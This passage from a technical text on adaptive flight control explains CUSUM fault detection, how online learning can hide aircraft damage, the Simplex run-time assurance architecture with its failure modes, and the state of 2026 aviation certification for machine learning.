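Suppose the monitor compares measured pitch acceleration with the prediction of a model of the undamaged aircraft, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 degrees per second squared. When the elevator tears, the average residual becomes −15·δ, where δ is the elevator's deflection from neutral in degrees. If the deflection is a third of a degree, the average residual has a magnitude of 5 degrees per second squared, or one standard deviation, which is too small to recognise in a single sample.

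A sequential test accumulates evidence over many samples. The British statistician E. S. Page published the best-known one, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, in 1954. For each residual r, measured in standard deviations, it calculates how much more likely r would be if the average had shifted by one. The logarithm of that ratio is r − 0.5, and the test adds these values up without letting the total fall below zero:

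S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − 0.5)

Residuals of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 2.1 give totals S of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 2.1. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. On average, S falls by 0.5 per sample in a healthy aircraft, which keeps it near zero, and rises by 0.5 per sample after the shift.

David Siegmund's standard approximation gives these averages for Gaussian noise, independent from sample to sample, at 100 samples a second:

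| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 24 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 15 | 58 hours | 0.3 seconds |
| 20 | 1 year | 0.4 seconds |
| 25 | 146 years | 0.5 seconds |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. A test that checked one residual at a time would need a threshold of 5.3 standard deviations to raise a false alarm only every 58 hours, and would take over 20 minutes on average to detect the same fault.

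A false-alarm rate that seems low for one aircraft may still be too high for a fleet. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would have about 170 false alarms a day at h = 15, and about one every four months at h = 25.

Real residuals are also less regular than this noise. A gust that shifts the average residual by half a standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 2.6 seconds at h = 15, although nothing has broken. The test also cannot detect a torn elevator that isn't moving, because the average residual is then zero. ARCADE's changepoint rule likewise compares "changed" with "unchanged" at every sample, but it uses the result to adjust its memory and does not raise an alarm.

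### How adaptation hides a fault

The delays in the table are based on a healthy model that stays fixed. If the monitor uses the learning model's residuals instead, the evidence of a failure disappears as the model adapts.

The faster the controller learns, the harder it is to detect a failure from its own residuals. For the same fault as before, with G as the only unknown and steady excitation, the average residual shrinks from 1 to λⁿ after n samples. With λ = 0.99, it stays above 0.5 for 69 samples, during which S rises by about 15.5 on average, barely enough to reach a threshold of 15. With λ = 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven samples, and S rises by only 1.7.

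Slow damage is even harder to detect. If wear reduces G by 1% of its original value every minute, an estimator with a one-second memory has an error of at most about 0.02% of that value. After 75 minutes the elevator has lost three quarters of its effectiveness. Tracking may still be good because the controller has raised its gain, but the aircraft has lost the same share of its control authority.

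*Physical AI* warns of the same danger in robots that learn on the job. A system that retrains on every deviation can learn to compensate for a machine that is wearing out. A loose camera mount, for example, needs repair and recalibration, but repeated failures on a new type of bottle cap that the robot observes correctly may justify more training.

A monitor can avoid this by running a frozen model of the healthy aircraft beside the learning one:

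| Frozen model's residual | Learning model's residual | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The aircraft is intact, or is moving too little to tell |
| Small | Large | The learner has gone wrong |
| Large | Large | The aircraft has changed and the learner has not caught up |
| Large | Small | The aircraft has changed and the learner has adapted |

The frozen model has to cover the whole flight envelope, because otherwise a change of airspeed looks like damage. A small residual in the learning model is only weak evidence that Ĝ is right, because a wrong model can still fit the data under feedback.

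### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance lets an unverified controller operate while a verified mechanism monitors it and can take over. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Simplex has a high-performance controller, a simple backup and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers need to verify only the backup and the decision module. A barrier filter intervenes less, changing individual commands without replacing the learning controller.

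The decision module needs a set R of states from which the backup keeps the plant within its limits indefinitely. Let τ be the time between checks plus the time the backup needs to take effect. The learner may stay in control only if R contains every state the plant could reach within τ, under any command the learner could send and any disturbance within the stated bounds.

If the condition holds at one check, the state will still be in R at the next. If the condition fails there, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. This is true however the learner chooses its commands.

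For the healthy aircraft, the limit is 20 degrees per second, and the backup δ = −0.15·q works from any state within it if the elevator responds instantly. Suppose τ is 0.02 seconds and the learner can command up to 25 degrees of elevator. A full deflection adds 500 degrees per second squared, so the backup must take over at 9.7 degrees per second. If the designer restricts the learner to 5 degrees of elevator, it can stay in control up to 17.6 degrees per second, though with weaker commands.

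A model monitor cannot replace this check on the state. If a learner wrongly holds the elevator at 5 degrees, a healthy aircraft's pitch rate rises from zero to 35 degrees per second in 0.3 seconds. This motion breaks the wing, but the residual stays at zero because the model of the healthy aircraft predicts the motion perfectly.

### When the failure invalidates the backup

The set R depends on the plant, and engineers calculate it and test the backup on an intact aircraft. The torn elevator makes both the learner's model and the backup wrong. The backup now gives dq/dt = +0.25·q, so it keeps the aircraft within limits only if the pitch rate is zero when it takes over. If the decision module hands over at 9.7 degrees per second, as designed, the wing breaks 2.9 seconds later.

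The handover can even cause the loss. Suppose the learner has found that G is 5 and raised its gain to 0.6, so that the aircraft is stable again. A monitor that uses a frozen model of the healthy aircraft correctly reports that the aircraft has changed. If the system then switches to the backup, it replaces a working gain with one that does not stabilize the damaged aircraft. Simplex protects well against faulty software, but its proof assumes that the machine is intact.

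One option is to design the backup controller for a class of faults. A gain of 0.6 stabilises the example aircraft after any loss of elevator effectiveness up to 92%. With the elevator intact and an actuator lag of 0.1 seconds, the aircraft is still stable but overshoots a commanded pitch rate by about 22%. That would be annoying in daily use but acceptable in an emergency. This backup does not help if the elevator has come off or works backwards, and a jammed control surface needs a backup that uses other controls.

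Several backups can cover more faults, but the system must then choose the right one. In the fuel-cell simulations, when an actuator fault was severe, usually none of the controllers in the bank could handle it. The flights of the drone with two missing rotors are better evidence for a dedicated backup, but they did not test whether the system could detect the fault or choose the right controller.

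Another option is to restrict the aircraft to states where the backup still works. Elevator effectiveness, G, grows with the square of airspeed, so a torn elevator with G = 5 at 70 metres per second has G = 1.6 at 40. With its gain of 0.6, the backup works only if G is at least 1.7, so the aircraft must fly at just over 40 metres per second or faster, if a stays the same. The crew would have to land faster than usual. Some restrictions have to be in force before the failure, as with the car that kept room for ice.

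The third response is to hand control to a person. The Citation was well suited to this because, as Konatala and colleagues describe, its normal controls run by cable from the pilots' yoke and pedals to the control surfaces, and its servo motors engage through clutches. After each of the two wrong-sign trials, the aircraft flew another trial on the same day. This is reasonable evidence that people can recover from a controller that has learned badly on a healthy aircraft at a safe altitude.

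A human can take over only with enough time, working instruments and a machine that a person can still control. Taking over is harder in a damaged aircraft. If a wing breaks after 2.8 seconds, a pilot who needs three seconds to recognise the problem is too late. The X-15 pilot also had misleading instruments.

### What aviation authorities accept in 2026

Certification rules for machine learning are still being prepared, and the published drafts mostly concern models that stop learning before they enter service. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write many of the standards that regulators accept as a means of compliance. Their first joint document on machine learning listed concerns about existing standards. According to EUROCAE (2021), that document and the planned standard cover only "offline" learning from historical data.

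SAE International and EUROCAE had not changed their position when they briefed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in August 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue of the standard to non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, and lists preventing online learning as one of the ways it limits risk. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, a principle that is hard to apply to a model whose coefficients change from one second to the next. At the time of the briefing, the two bodies planned to publish the first issue in June 2026 and leave reinforcement learning to a second.

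The draft also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The draft covers only level C and below. A primary flight controller normally needs level A, so the draft would exclude a learned one even if it were frozen.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. At first it will accept supervised learning only below levels A and B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning systematic evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. Developers must show that their data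 are correct, complete and representative of a defined operating domain. The system must also record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

Most of this evidence cannot exist in advance for a controller that learns after a failure, because its training data come from the next few seconds of flight. An applicant would instead have to show that the algorithm behaves acceptably on any data it might receive in that time, including noisy, uninformative or misleading data. Certification already examines equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensors, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. In an online learner, these faults also corrupt the training data.

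In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention learning in flight, and including reinforcement learning does not imply that EASA accepts it, because reinforcement learning can take place entirely before deployment.

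EASA published its first regulatory proposal, as distinct from a concept paper, in November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal, which would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

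It is unclear how far these rules reach. An RLS estimator with four coefficients runs fixed, traceable code, so an applicant could argue that its coefficients are internal states, like those of a navigation filter, and not a machine-learning model. Konatala and colleagues generated their flight code with a tool that supports the ordinary aviation software standard, DO-178C. But even an estimator that follows its equations exactly can give a coefficient the wrong sign. Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no adaptive flight control system had FAA certification for use in US national airspace, although the sources they cite for this date from 2005 and 1992.

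Their tests also show that adequate evidence is hard to define. To check sensitivity, they varied the forgetting factor by 1% either way and found that performance changed smoothly. But lowering the factor by 1% from its nominal 0.99593 shortens the estimator's memory from 245 samples to 71, and raising it by 1% puts it above 1, which gives older data more weight than newer data.

### Freezing the controller before it flies

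The main argument for freezing the controller is that engineers then test the same one that will fly. They can repeat a test, reproduce an incident and know that all aircraft in a fleet behave alike. Freezing also rules out bursting, wind-up and adaptation that gradually hides wear. Developers can still improve the controller by collecting data in service and releasing a new version later.

*Physical AI* describes a process for updating the controllers of laboratory robots after a failure. A revised controller needs new physical trials under the conditions that caused the failure, on tasks the robot used to complete, and on representative variations. A few machines then run it under supervision, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, while others keep the old version for comparison. If results worsen, the operators restore the previous configuration, check the calibration and test the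 machine before returning it to work. This process suits new tasks and gradual change. It cannot help an aircraft whose elevator tears in flight, and reverting to the old software would not repair the elevator.

The argument against freezing a controller is that it can no longer adapt if the aircraft changes. In the Citation simulations described earlier, online learning improved tracking after a failure, but frozen policies also kept control. The case for learning in flight is therefore strongest for failures in which any fixed controller would lose the aircraft.

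This suggests reversing the roles in Simplex. A verified fixed controller would fly the intact aircraft while a learner updated its model without controlling the aircraft. The learner would take over only if the fixed controller was failing. In the torn-elevator example, if *a* is known, λ = 0.99 and excitation is steady, the estimate falls from 20 to about 10.5 in the first second. If the learner takes over then, its gain of 0.29 is enough to stabilise the aircraft, and the pitch rate peaks at 12.8 degrees per second.

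The arrangement keeps unverified learning out of normal flight and uses it where the backup cannot help. But it makes false alarms more dangerous than in ordinary Simplex, because each one puts a healthy aircraft under the unverified controller. The decision module should therefore wait for evidence that the fixed controller is losing control, such as a pitch rate that keeps growing despite full corrective commands, but waiting uses up part of the 2.8 seconds before the wing breaks.
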